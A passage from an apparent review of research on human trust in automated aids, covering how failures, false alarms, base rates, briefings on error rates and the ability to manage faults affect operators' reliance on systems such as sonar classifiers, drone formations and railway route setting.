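Participants probably could not tell when the aid had failed, because the images were so close to an even split that answers were hard to check. An operator who does not notice an error has no reason to lose trust because of it. Holland and colleagues suspect that feedback would have helped participants judge both their own performance and the aid's. The researchers also excluded 59 of the 139 people they recruited, whose poor first answers suggested they were not paying attention, so the result may not hold for less careful users.

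The two experiments suggest that what operators can see and what they expected beforehand affect their trust at least as much as the number of failures does. They do not support a general rule about how quickly operators lose and gain trust.

*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) examines the claim in a computer model. Simulated people work with simulated robots and adjust their trust after each success or failure, following rules that Kalluri chose. A failure has 1.5 times the effect of a success. The middle column below shows what total losses divided by total gains would be if trust depended on nothing else. The right-hand column shows the simulation's results.

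| Robot reliability | Losses / gains, from outcomes alone | Losses / gains, in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.50 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 0.37 |
| 70% | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| 90% | 0.17 | 0.13 |

A ratio below 1 means that trust rose more than it fell. Kalluri attributes the low ratios partly to the scarcity of failures, which makes sense for a robot that is 90 percent reliable. But scarcity cannot explain why gains were almost twice as large as losses at 30 percent reliability, where failures should greatly outnumber successes. Something else in the model must have raised trust, most likely the rules that let robots restore it through communication and openness. The simulation therefore shows only that, under these rules, trust need not fall overall when failures are weighted more heavily than successes.

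The simulated people's final trust also depended heavily on their initial trust. Those who began at 70 on a 100-point scale and worked with robots that were 40 percent reliable ended at 73, while those who began at 20 and worked with robots that were 90 percent reliable ended at 38. These results reflect the model's settings and are not evidence that real crews would keep trusting a robot that fails more often than it succeeds.

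Even the weight of 1.5 needs checking. Kalluri attributes it to a 2021 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues, but gives the size of that meta-analysis as 69 studies in one passage and 142 in another.

### Why some anomalies do more damage than others

#### Timing

Early failures damage trust because the operator has seen little else. An operator may switch an aid off after a failure in the first hour, and one who never switches it back on cannot see it improve. Late failures also damage trust, because they are fresh in the operator's memory. In experiments with robots, a failure at the end of a task can lower the trust people report afterwards more than an earlier one does.

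The inertia in Lee and Moray's model helps to reconcile these effects. If 60 percent of a fault's effect on trust carries over from each trial to the next, only about 8 percent remains after five good trials. A questionnaire at the end of the mission would therefore show little effect from an early fault, even if the operator had spent ten anxious minutes flying by hand because of it, but would show the full effect of a fault in the last trial.

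#### False alarms and misses

Joachim Meyer, a researcher on warning systems, distinguished compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is carrying on with something else because the alarm is silent. Many researchers use "reliance" for any use of a system, so "acting on silence" is a clearer term for Meyer's second category. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* uses Meyer's distinction to study errors in pilots' diagnostic aids.

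In principle, false alarms should reduce operators' compliance with alerts, and misses should make them less willing to assume that an area is clear because the system gave no alert. A sonar operator who has investigated a dozen rocks that the software marked as possible mines will be slower to investigate the next alert. One who has found a mine that the software did not mark will go back to searching the whole image.

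False alarms are more visible to operators than misses. For example, a radar classifier might check 1,000 harmless contacts and ten hostile ones, wrongly flag 50 of the harmless ones, and miss one of the hostile ones. It would be right about 95 percent of the time, but only nine of its 59 alarms would be real. The operator would see that about five in six alarms were false and might never learn of the miss. An operator who judged the classifier by its alarms alone would conclude that it hardly works.

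*On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007) suggests that false alarms do broader damage than misses. Thirty-two students did a tracking task while an aid helped them monitor a system for failures. An aid prone to misses seemed to affect only whether they relied on it when it gave no alarm. An aid prone to false alarms made them less willing both to respond to its alarms and to rely on it when it was silent, and it hurt their overall performance more. Perhaps an operator who has seen too many false alarms stops thinking of the aid as competent at all.

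For a military crew, misses can be at least as serious as false alarms. A false alarm about a seabed object takes up a few minutes, while a miss may lead to the loss of a ship. With a weapon, however, a false alarm can lead the crew to fire on a friendly aircraft. Designers usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, so they need to know the consequences of each as well as its effect on trust.

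#### Errors on easy tasks

Operators can compare a classifier's labels with their own. If it misses a tank standing in an open field, they may doubt it everywhere.

In *Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automated Aids* (2006), Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson had participants look for targets with the help of an automated aid. In the first experiment, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. People who had seen it fail on easy trials trusted it less, and they disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where they needed help most. In the second experiment, false alarms on easy trials had much the same effect as misses.

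This loss of trust would make sense if the system were a human colleague, since someone who cannot recognise a tank in the open will probably not recognise one under camouflage. But a machine may find different things difficult. A classifier might miss the tank in the open because of an unusual camera angle and still detect camouflaged ones by their heat, in which case its operator would be wrong to ignore it at night. Knowing in advance which errors to expect might prevent some of this undertrust.

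#### Correct but surprising behaviour

Lee and Moray's equation has no term for a correct action that looks wrong, because the experimenters decided what counted as a fault. The grid search by Dekarske and colleagues comes closer to this kind of anomaly. One software searcher swept the grid row by row. Another went straight to each odd circle. This was far more efficient, but it looked much like the path of a third searcher that moved at random.

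In an earlier analysis of trust in these searchers, two of the researchers found that people gave higher ratings to searchers that reported more of the circles, and also to those whose strategy was easier to follow. Operators may therefore trust a drone less when it takes the best route for reasons they cannot see.

### When is a poor aid worse than none?

If an aid fails often enough, its operator would do better without it. Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon estimated this threshold in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007), which combined results from about 20 studies. They fitted a line relating an aid's reliability to its effect on performance, and estimated that aids hurt performance when their reliability was below about 70 percent and helped when it was higher.

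This figure is the point where a line fitted to scattered results crosses zero, and a somewhat higher or lower crossing would also fit them. More importantly, the point where an aid starts to help depends on how well the operator could do the task alone. For both reasons, the figure is not a standard that any aid must meet, though engineers can easily mistake it for one.

Consider an operator who labels every contact as hostile or harmless and then sees the aid's label. When they disagree, the operator sometimes switches to the aid's answer. If the operator is equally likely to switch whether the aid is right or wrong, the effect on accuracy is:

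change in accuracy = share of disagreements in which the operator switches × (aid's accuracy − operator's own accuracy)

If an operator who is right 80 percent of the time switches to the answer of a 70 percent accurate aid in 40 percent of their disagreements, the operator's accuracy falls to 76 percent. With the same aid and switching rate, an operator who is right 60 percent of the time improves to 64 percent. Switching raises accuracy only when the aid is more accurate than the operator, so no single break-even figure applies to both operators.

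In the colour experiment by Holland and colleagues, participants switched to answers from an aid that was 50 percent reliable, and its advice lowered their accuracy. Every participant they kept had been right on at least 56.7 percent of their first answers, so the aid was less accurate than each of them over the whole task. When the aid was highly reliable, its advice raised their accuracy.

Operators can outperform the formula if they recognise bad advice. The volunteers in the tornado rescue accepted good routes more often than poor ones after checking them, and people who can tell good advice from bad may benefit from an aid that is less accurate than they are. Checking takes time, though. Wickens and Dixon found that an aid's reliability affected performance more strongly when workload was high, which suggests that busy people depended on the aid and suffered more from its errors.

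The mix of errors also matters. If only one contact in a hundred is hostile, a detector that never sounds is right 99 percent of the time but useless, because it misses every hostile contact. A very sensitive detector with many false alarms could be right less than 70 percent of the time and still be worth having if alarms are easy to check and a miss would sink the ship.

Military experimenters often choose a "low" reliability close to the estimated threshold. The aids for Army aviators and Gray Eagle crews were 70 percent reliable at their worst. In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, participants looked for troop movements in satellite data with a simulated system that was right 67 or 84 percent of the time. If an aid that is about 70 percent reliable leaves people roughly as well off as having none, they lose little whether they use it or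 ignore it. This may be one reason participants in such experiments do not always behave clearly differently with good and poor aids.

### Does one faulty drone lower trust in the others?

An operator who supervises several machines has to decide whether a fault in one is a reason to trust the others less. Lopez et al. (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, illustrate the two possible responses with a car whose adaptive cruise control fails. A driver who loses trust only in the cruise control shows component-specific trust, while one who also begins to doubt the car's other automated functions shows system-wide trust. Researchers call the spread of distrust from a faulty component to working ones the pull-down effect, or contagion.

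Mator and Piper, in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, trace this research to a laboratory experiment by Keller and Rice (2009), in which errors by an unreliable aid lowered trust in reliable ones. In later tasks of this type, participants monitored several gauges, each with an aid that reported failures. They tended to treat the aids as a unit, so they trusted an aid that was always right less when it was next to one that was right 70 percent of the time.

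It can be reasonable for operators to trust other systems less after one behaves abnormally. Suppose a pilot thinks there is a 10 percent chance that all four drones in a formation have a bad software update, and a 90 percent chance that none do. A drone with the update lags behind in half of its missions, and one without it lags in 2 percent. The pilot sees one drone lag while the other three keep up. By Bayes' rule, the chance that all four have the bad update rises to about 27 percent, and the chance that each of the other three will lag on the next mission rises from about 7 to 15 percent. The pilot should trust those three a little less. If the first drone had lagged because of a damaged wing, the pilot would have no reason to doubt the others. The pull-down effect is a calibration failure only when operators doubt the other systems more than the shared causes justify.

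Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory and colleagues looked for the effect in fighter pilots. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes their experiment with 13 current and retired pilots, who had flown aircraft such as the F-16 and F-35. In a realistic cockpit simulator, each pilot flew six scenarios with four drones, watched them for errors, and then chose one to strike a ground target. All the drones worked properly in two scenarios. In the other four, one drone fell behind in the formation and then corrected itself.

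Each pilot provided 24 observations of drones. Four were of a faulty drone, 12 were of a sound drone flying beside a faulty one, and eight were of drones in formations without a fault. If distrust had spread from faulty drones to their neighbours, the pilots should have trusted the 12 less than the eight. The experiment found no significant difference.

The researchers also tried to help the pilots tell the drones apart. In some scenarios all four drones had the same name, SNAKE or LION, and in others two were named SNAKE and two LION, with suggested differences in capability. This had no clear effect on trust. Lyons thought the scenario might not have given the pilots enough reason to care about the difference.

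Experience is one explanation for the contrast with the laboratory results. Fighter pilots are used to judging the aircraft around them individually, while students watching a row of similar gauges may not judge each one separately. But the experiment did not include novices in the same simulator, so it cannot show that experience caused the difference.

The design also made it unusually easy to identify the faulty drone. The error was visible, brief and confined to one aircraft. If a pilot failed to report it within 20 seconds, an air battle manager identified it over the headset, so every pilot learned which drone had failed. Pilots in combat may have much less information about the source of a fault. In the F-16 experiment by Scielzo and Lin, for example, a pilot who saw a wrong confidence figure would have had to open each aircraft's sensor data to look for the source. Distrust might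 spread more easily when pilots cannot locate the fault.

With only 13 pilots, the experiment could also have missed a small pull-down effect. Lyons called for replication with other people and in other settings. Still, a finding from pilots is more relevant to an air force than another from students, and it gives commanders some reason to doubt that one drone behaving abnormally will ruin a pilot's trust in the whole formation.

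Unreliable drones raised the pilots' workload. After each scenario, the pilots rated how mentally demanding each drone had been to work with, and their ratings were significantly higher for the unreliable ones. They also reported a lower workload for drones they trusted more. That correlation does not show that trust reduces workload, since a fault can both lower trust and give the pilot more to do.

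Distrust may add to an operator's workload. Scielzo and Lin warn that pilots who lose trust in a drone may start to micromanage it. A pilot supervising four drones who keeps checking whether one is still in position has less time for the other three, even if the pilot trusts those three as much as before.

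## Does telling operators about a system's errors improve their decisions?

The fighter pilots in the study by Lyons and colleagues learned which drone had failed only after it fell behind. Commanders can also describe a system's weaknesses before a mission, which takes little effort and requires no change to the machine. For instance, when briefing a crew on software that looks for mines in sonar images, they might warn that the software makes mistakes, say how often it raises false alarms, or explain that it confuses boulders with mines.

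Warning operators that a system makes errors prepares them for the first one. Telling them the error rate helps them decide how much weight to give the system, and explaining why it errs may help them recognise which alarms to doubt. In experiments, such information has had clearer effects on operators' trust and reliance than on the accuracy of their decisions.

### A warning without a number

People often expect too much of a new aid. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) asked students at Cameron University in Oklahoma to look for a camouflaged soldier in slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby US Army base. An automated aid gave its own answer for each slide. At first, the students considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the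 aid might err.

A warning might soften this reaction by lowering expectations. *Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) cites research in which failures most damaged the trust of people who had high expectations of automation. But an operator who hears only that an aid "is not perfect" doesn't know whether it is right 99 percent of the time or 60 percent, so the warning alone cannot calibrate trust.

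### What a false-alarm rate leaves out

Suppose a survey produces 1,000 sonar images, of which 20 contain a mine. An aid finds 90 percent of the mines and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other images. It raises 18 true alarms and 98 false ones, so about 16 percent of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags 20 percent instead, the false alarms double to 196 and the share of alarms that are real falls to about 8 percent.

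An operator who hears that the aid has "a false-alarm rate of 10 percent" could easily conclude that nine alarms in ten are real. That would be true only if half of the images contained a mine. The proportion of images that contain a mine is the base rate, and an error rate misleads operators who do not know it. The table assumes that the aid always finds 90 percent of the mines:

| Mines in 1,000 images | Mine-free images wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
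|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| 20 | 20% | 18 | 196 | 8% |
| 200 | 10% | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 500 | 10% | 450 | 50 | 90% |

Statisticians call the last column the positive predictive value. An operator needs this figure when an alarm sounds, but a manufacturer cannot supply it because it depends on how common mines are in the waters being surveyed as well as on the aid. A crew that trains on images full of mines and then surveys an almost clear channel will find that far more of its alarms are false than it expected, even though the aid works as before.

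An aid can be useful even when most of its alarms are false. In the first row of the table, an alarm raises the chance that an image contains a mine from 2 percent to 16 percent. Only two of the 884 unflagged images contain a mine, a chance of about 0.2 percent. A crew with little time should therefore start with the 116 flagged images. But if the briefing mentions only that five in six alarms are false, the crew may stop checking the flagged images.

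### Seventy students and a mine detector

Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, tested the effect of telling people an aid's false-alarm rate. They recruited 70 adults (average age 20) at Dalhousie University in Canada. Participants played a naval commander checking sonar images from an uncrewed submarine. They clicked on the spot where they saw a mine, or on a box marked "NO MINE". The researchers had inserted artificial mines into half of the images.

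Each participant completed two blocks of 50 images without help and two blocks of 100 with an aid that drew a rectangle around suspected mines. The aid had a low false-alarm setting in one of these blocks and a high one in the other, and the order varied between participants. It was right equally often at both settings, but its mistakes differed:

| | Low setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|
| Mines flagged | 39 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
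| Mine-free images wrongly flagged | 6 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| Images labelled correctly | 83 of 100 | 83 of 100 |
| Alarms that were real | 87% | 79% |
| Unflagged images that contained a mine | 20% | 12% |

The experimenter told all participants in advance that the aid was imperfect and showed them an example of each kind of mistake. Before each block with the aid, half of the participants also learned whether the setting was high or low and what the false-alarm rate was. Because everyone received the warning, the experiment can show only the effect of adding this information, not the effect of the warning itself. Nobody got feedback on their answers during these blocks, so participants who weren't told the rate had to work out for themselves how good the aid was.

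#### Trust

The informed group trusted the aid more, though the difference was modest and accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in trust between participants. The setting had no detectable effect on trust, which is reasonable because the aid was right equally often at both settings.

It is unclear whether the informed group's higher trust was better calibrated, since questionnaire scores cannot be compared with accuracy. The participants also had little need of the aid, because in the second block without it they were right about 84 percent of the time, slightly more often than the aid.

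#### Reliance

Knocton and colleagues inferred reliance from response bias, which is a person's general tendency to answer "mine" or "no mine":

response bias = −0.5 × (z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate))

The hit rate is the share of mines the participant reported, and the false-alarm rate is the share of mine-free images in which the participant reported a mine. The function z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A result of zero means the participant favored neither answer, and a positive result means they tended to answer "no mine".

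In the uninformed group, the average fell from 1.12 at the low setting to 1.01 at the high one, meaning that these participants reported mines more readily when the aid also reported them more readily. The informed group's average hardly changed, from 1.12 to 1.09. The researchers saw the uninformed group's shift as a possible sign of automation bias, since the proportion of images with mines had not changed.

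But a steady response bias is not necessarily a better one. All four averages are well above zero, so both groups leaned towards "no mine" although half of the images contained one. The uninformed participants moved closer to zero, so they may have partly corrected this tendency, even if only by following the aid.

#### Accuracy

Knowing the false-alarm rate did not significantly improve participants' ability to distinguish mines from other objects. Overall, they were right on 81 percent of images at the low setting and 82 percent at the high one. At the high setting, they were significantly worse at distinguishing mines from other objects than in the second block without the aid.

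Signal detection theory, the mathematics behind the response bias formula, gives a rough estimate of how much better the participants could have done. A person who is right 84 percent of the time alone, makes mistakes unrelated to the aid's, and gives each alarm and each silence the optimal weight would be right about 90 percent of the time at either setting. The participants gained nothing measurable from an aid that was nearly as accurate as they were, and being told its false-alarm rate did not show them how to use it.

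The information participants received may be part of the reason. According to the script, the aid would raise a false alarm on 24 or 12 percent of "the trials", but these were the rates for mine-free images only. The rates across all images were 12 and 6 percent. The script printed in the paper also states that the aid may detect fewer mines at the high setting, when it actually detected more. This may be a printing error, but if participants heard this version, they were misinformed about misses.

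The script also left out the share of alarms that were real. Knocton and colleagues suggest testing the effect of giving operators this figure next, and cite work in which operators were especially sensitive to it when targets were rare. The figure would matter much more at sea than in the experiment. If only 2 percent of images contained a mine, about 12 percent of alarms would be real at the low setting and 7 percent at the high one. The aid's overall accuracy, which was equal at both settings in the experiment, would be 88 percent at the low setting and 76 percent at the high one.

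Trained sonar operators might also make better use of an error rate. According to the study, novices can easily mistake a false alarm for a real mine, while an experienced operator would spot the aid's mistakes sooner.

### When "unknown" can mean a friend

Soldiers face a similar problem with combat identification devices, which work like IFF on aircraft. A unit on the soldier's rifle sends a query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If no reply comes, the device reports "unknown". The target may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed.

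In *Trust and reliance on an automated combat identification system* (2009), Wang, Jamieson and Hollands had 24 participants decide whether to shoot at targets in a simulation, with and without the system. The system's reliability varied, and the researchers told half of the participants how reliable it was. The informed participants adjusted their response bias to the system's reliability more appropriately than the others.

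This result is more encouraging than that of the mine-detection experiment, where the information produced at most a stable response bias. But response bias here means a person's readiness to shoot, and adjusting that is different from getting better at telling friends from enemies. In this study, belief in the device's reliability also did not correlate with reliance on it, whereas trust correlated with both. People may therefore know how reliable a system is without acting on that knowledge.

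The probability that an "unknown" target is an enemy also depends on the proportion of enemies among the targets a patrol meets. Suppose one transponder in ten fails. If the patrol meets 50 friends and 50 enemies, the device reports "unknown" for five friends and all 50 enemies, so about 91 percent of the "unknown" targets are enemies. If the patrol meets 90 friends and ten enemies, the device reports "unknown" for nine friends and all ten enemies, so only about 53 percent are enemies. A soldier who has learned that nine transponders in ten work, and who therefore treats every "unknown" target as 90 percent likely to be an enemy, would be about right in the first case and dangerously wrong in the second.

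Soldiers who are told a device's reliability verbally also have to remember the figure when they need it. In *Beyond identity* (2011), Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson put the reliability information on the device's display instead. Participants relied on the device more appropriately when the display combined this information with the target's identity than when it showed the two separately.

Accuracy figures can also make decisions worse. The Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions* describes a cancer-detection experiment in which people performed worse when told how accurate an AI system was, and became biased towards answering that cancer was present. The researchers blamed over-reliance on the AI. A high accuracy figure may reassure people enough that they stop looking carefully at the image.

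### Can an explanation excuse too much?

An explanation of why a system fails seems more useful than a number because it might help the operator predict individual errors. Critics worry that it could also lead operators to excuse the system's errors. A person who learns that shadows can look like a soldier may blame each mistake on a shadow and keep trusting the aid, even though it is wrong just as often as before.

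Dzindolet and colleagues' camouflage experiments support this worry. Students who knew why the aid might err trusted and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

Relying more on an aid can also improve decisions. In *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids*, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) ran three experiments with nearly 275 students on a visual detection task and found a bias towards relying on themselves. Persuading such people to use an aid helps them if it is more accurate than they are, so a rise in trust alone cannot show whether an explanation helped or harmed.

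An explanation can improve decisions if operators can use it to tell good outputs from bad ones. For example, the classifier does well over open sea but badly in clutter, so an operator who is right 80 percent of the time alone would reach 85 percent by accepting its labels only at sea. An operator who is told that coastlines confuse the classifier, but has no chart showing where the coast is, can't do this. If the explanation is convincing enough that this operator starts to accept every label, accuracy drops to 75 percent.

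Explaining individual recommendations avoids this problem because the operator can check each one. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes a 2024 experiment in which participants assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions with help from a 75 percent reliable automated adviser. They made better use of the adviser when they could see how it had reached its recommendation. Information about its confidence did not help.

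### Railway signallers and an automated colleague

The experiments with students were too short for anyone to learn a system thoroughly. Balfe and colleagues instead studied 21 railway signallers in the UK, all with at least five years' experience using Automated Route Setting. This system sets routes for trains from the timetable and decides which goes first when trains run late. Signallers supervise it and can override it by setting a route themselves or by disabling it on part of the track.

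A researcher sat beside the signallers for 24 sessions of 90 minutes and recorded every five seconds what they were doing. On average, they spent 48 percent of their time only monitoring and 9 percent intervening. Time spent intervening ranged from 1 to 19 percent and varied widely even between signallers who worked at the same desk at the same time of day. The signallers also rated 19 statements about the system, most of them on aspects of trust.

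Balfe and colleagues compared the eight signallers who intervened least, relative to others at the same desk, with the five who intervened most. Those who intervened least were more likely to say they trusted the system, understood how it worked and understood why it made its decisions. The two groups' ratings of its competence did not differ significantly. The researchers concluded that understanding may matter more than competence in real workplaces, contrary to what laboratory studies suggest.

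A simpler explanation for the lack of a difference in competence ratings is that the signallers gave much the same answers. They all agreed that the system performed well in normal conditions and strongly disagreed that it did during disruption, so their ratings cannot explain why some intervene more than others. Competence may still have a large effect on how much signallers in general rely on the system.

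This agreement is probably the study's best evidence about calibration. The signallers knew where the automation failed, and most considered it less capable than themselves, but only one chose to work without it. Earlier research had found that signallers rarely switched it off completely except during extreme disruption. Their behaviour is consistent with that of an operator who accepts the classifier's labels at sea but ignores them in clutter.

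The link between understanding and fewer interventions is weaker evidence. The researchers asked the signallers how well they understood the system but did not test them. The signallers who intervened least were also more likely to agree that the system gives explicit information about its intended actions, although it does not show which route it will set. Some of them may simply have liked the system and rated it favourably on everything, including how well they understood it.

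The comparison also involved only 13 people and many statistical tests. With 19 statements and three kinds of behaviour, about three tests would be significant by chance alone, and nine were. The division into groups is uncertain too, because one signaller observed twice at the same desk intervened much more in one session than in the other, though the trains ran smoothly both times.

The researchers also did not measure whether fewer interventions led to fewer delays. An intervention may be an unnecessary interruption or a timely correction. The signallers who intervened least were also more likely to feel certain that the system would cope with a situation even when they had no reason to expect it to. Signallers with more time away from signalling tasks rated the system easier to understand and reported more confidence in decisions they were unsure about. Balfe and colleagues warned that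 this combination could lead to complacency. Their data cannot show that understanding caused the confidence, but the data contain no evidence that operators who feel they understand a system are more careful with it.

The signallers had years to learn when the system fails. Military operators who are new to a system depend much more on what colleagues tell them, but on the cruiser USS Gettysburg, one watch did not tell the next about known faults.

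## How does the ability to handle an anomaly affect reliance?

Hearing about a fault from the previous watch helps a crew only if the crew can do something about it. An operator who knows that a drone drifts left can steer it back, but an operator who knows that a missile sometimes loses its guidance after launch can only decide whether to fire it.

Manageability is how far an operator can limit the harm from an anomaly. The operator has to notice the anomaly, work out what is wrong, have the authority and means to act, have enough time, and return the system to a safe state. Someone who gets through each of these five steps nine times out of ten will handle only about 59 percent of anomalies, because failing at any one step means failing overall.

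Manageability is a synthesis of findings about separate steps, mostly from civilian tasks, and is not an established scale. Researchers have long divided the problem in a similar way, however. In 1976, Curry and Gai split the response to a system failure into detecting, identifying and correcting it. None of the experiments below varied all five steps, so they support parts of the idea better than the whole.

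### Noticing that something is wrong

Operators are worse at noticing failures when they have other work to do. Lee and See's review describes experiments from the 1980s and 1990s in which people who only had to monitor automation detected almost all of its failures. People who also had other tasks, including experienced pilots, did worse, especially when the automation was highly reliable. In one flight simulation, participants took back engine monitoring for ten minutes and were much better afterwards at detecting failures of the automated monitor.

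Trust also affects how closely people watch automation. John Lee's *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992) describes four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant. In the last, operators monitored automation more often when they distrusted it. An operator who trusts a drone because its faults are easy to correct might therefore watch it less, and not notice the next fault until it is too late to correct.

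Operators who have switched an aid off may not notice that it has improved, especially if it carries out actions. They can watch software that circles possible targets while ignoring its suggestions, but they cannot see how an autopilot would have flown while they fly the drone themselves. Lee and See suggest that this is one reason trust does not fully recover when automation improves.

### Predictable and variable faults

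Suppose a drone's camera always places targets 20 metres too far north. An operator who knows this can correct each position by subtracting 20 metres. If another camera is wrong by only 10 metres, but in a different direction each time, the operator cannot correct for it. The larger fault does more harm until the operator understands it, but less harm after that.

In *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996), Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray reported that in a simulated pasteurisation plant, any sign of incompetence in the automation lowered trust, even when it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Lee and See cite this work and a later study as finding that a small fault with unpredictable results lowered trust more than a large but constant error. They add that trust can grow despite a systematic fault if operators find a way to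 control the fault, and that people rely on faulty automation when they know about the fault beforehand.

These findings fit the idea that people tolerate faults they can manage. Another possible explanation is that a variable fault suggests something unknown is wrong with the machine, which alone may be a reasonable ground for an operator to distrust it. The cause of a fault may also matter, since Lee and See cite evidence that sabotage affects trust differently from a hardware or software failure. An enemy deceiving a sensor also has good reason to keep the sensor's errors unpredictable.

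Later attempts to repeat Muir and Moray's work have given it less support. In the thesis *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), Jieun Lee rebuilt the plant and tested 12 male students, then ran the task again with engineering students. Lee concludes that whether a failure occurred, and what type it was, can have relatively small effects on trust in such tasks. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists a 2021 article by Lee and colleagues as a failed replication of *Trust in automation. Part II*.

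The word "failed" does not refer specifically to the finding about predictable faults. Jieun Lee's results also contradicted the original account of how trust develops, in which faith in the machine comes first. In its entry, FORRT says only that the patterns in the data were inconsistent with the earlier ones. Twelve students are also too few to rule out a moderate effect. Still, the finding that unpredictable faults have a greater effect, which Lee and See described as consistent in 2004, now looks less secure.

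### A ground robot that needed help

An experiment with a simulated armed robot comes closer to testing whether operators trust a poor system more once they know how to correct it. In *Mixed Initiative Team Performance Assessment System (MITPAS) For Training and Operation*, Freedy, De Visser and colleagues (2007) recruited 12 people aged 18 to 25, most with several years' experience of video games. Each participant controlled an uncrewed ground vehicle for a reconnaissance platoon and had to clear a route by destroying six enemies. The vehicle could aim and fire by itself with low, medium or high competence, and participants completed five missions at each level.

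Participants trained for about an hour and a half, learning to recognise the symptoms of poor targeting and poor firing and how to respond to each. They could select a target manually, turn the vehicle towards it, or drive closer to improve accuracy. They were told to override the vehicle only when they thought this would shorten the mission.

Without help, the low-competence vehicle almost always missed. Over five missions with it, participants became faster, their workload fell to about the same level as with the better vehicles, and their trust rose from 58 to 78 on a 100-point scale. Trust in the high-competence vehicle stayed at about 90. Trust in the medium one stayed at about 85, declining slightly, and participants hardly improved at using it.

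Freedy and colleagues explain that operators adjusted better to a vehicle with clear failings than to one whose competence was hard to judge. Once operators knew that the weak vehicle would make mistakes, they trusted it to make them. But participants were not good at predicting what it would do. When asked partway through a mission whether the vehicle would kill more enemies in the next minute, they were right about 60 percent of the time with the weak vehicle and about 85 percent with the others. The researchers attributed the lower accuracy to the weak vehicle's less consistent firing.

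A better explanation may be that participants had learned to make most shots hit by driving closer, so they did not need to know which ones would miss. This would also explain how trust could rise while participants were intervening to help the vehicle, since they relied on it to shoot but not to choose its position.

The experiment can't confirm this, because it didn't include an equally weak vehicle that participants couldn't help. Trust in the weak vehicle also started lower, so it had more room to rise, and participants may have been rating how well their missions went. With only 12 people, the evidence is suggestive at best.

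Participants who began with the weak vehicle also drove more by hand when they later used the better ones. They had learned to compensate and apparently kept doing so when it was no longer necessary. However, the 12 participants were split among six vehicle orders, so only two people followed each order.

### Confidence in taking over

Recovery often means doing the machine's job by hand, so reliance should depend on how well operators think they can do that job. John Lee tested this in the second pasteurisation experiment by asking operators to rate their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in controlling the plant manually. Operators with high self-confidence and low trust tended to choose manual control, while those with low self-confidence were more inclined to leave the controllers on. Lee and Moray's 1994 paper, which has the same title as the thesis, is the usual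 reference for this work.

A statistical model based on trust and self-confidence over time, together with each operator's individual bias, accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 percent of the variation in use of the three controllers. In the third experiment, the model also described operators' behaviour with different faults. The percentages include the effect of the individual biases, which corresponded to operators' general attitudes towards automation, so they do not measure how much trust and self-confidence would explain on their own.

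Lee and See describe a similar pattern in drivers using an imperfect navigation aid. The aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more in a familiar city, where drivers were confident of finding their own way, than in an unfamiliar one. A military operator with a good alternative to an aid might stop using it after an error that a less confident colleague would tolerate.

However, an operator's self-confidence may not match their skill. They may feel sure they can land a drone by hand after months without practice, or doubt an ability they have maintained through training. The pasteurisation model describes what operators chose, and their choices could have been wrong.

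### Seventeen aviators and an off switch

In a study that Ranes and colleagues ran between 2024 and 2025, Army aviators could take back any of their four tasks by switching off the automation on an on-screen panel. The panel prompted them to switch the automation on when their performance on a task fell below a threshold. Their workload ratings averaged 20.8 when they accepted a prompt and 15.9 when they did not.

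Automation helped the aviators perform better, and each additional 10 percent of the time that it was on was associated with a 1.06-point gain in task score. But it did not lower their workload ratings. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept monitoring the automation, which would be consistent with their remaining responsible for the result. The ability to intervene may therefore keep workload from falling, because operators who want to use it have to keep watching.

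The researchers also found that how long the automation stayed on was more strongly associated with operators switching it on without a prompt (estimated effect 0.309) than with their accepting a prompt (0.193). They interpret this as a sign that operators rely more on automation when they have chosen it themselves, and recommend that designers preserve this choice.

The timing of the prompts offers a simpler explanation. An aviator could hand over a task in the first few seconds of a trial, but a prompt came only after performance had dropped, which left less time for the automation to be on. The difference itself is uncertain, because the two estimates are less than two standard errors apart if treated as independent.

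The study could not show whether an off switch increases reliance, because every aviator had one. It also did not measure how well the aviators diagnosed or recovered from the automation's errors. A direct test would give some aviators a working override and others none, and the automation would fail equally often for both groups. Military systems differ in this respect. F-16 pilots can override the system that pulls their aircraft away from the ground, while Patriot crews in 2003 resorted to a standby workaround.

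### When is it worth relying on a faulty system?

A simple rule shows how manageability could change the right decision. An operator should rely on a system when

p × (1 − d × r) × C < M

Here, p is the chance of an anomaly during a mission, and C is the loss if nobody stops it. The operator notices the anomaly in time with probability d and then recovers from it with probability r, which depends on diagnosis, authority, means and skill. M is the expected loss from doing the task manually, which isn't zero because people also make mistakes.

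With invented values of p = 0.05, C = 100 and M = 3, the rule gives these results:

| Situation | d | r | Expected loss from relying | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can manage the anomaly | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | Manual |
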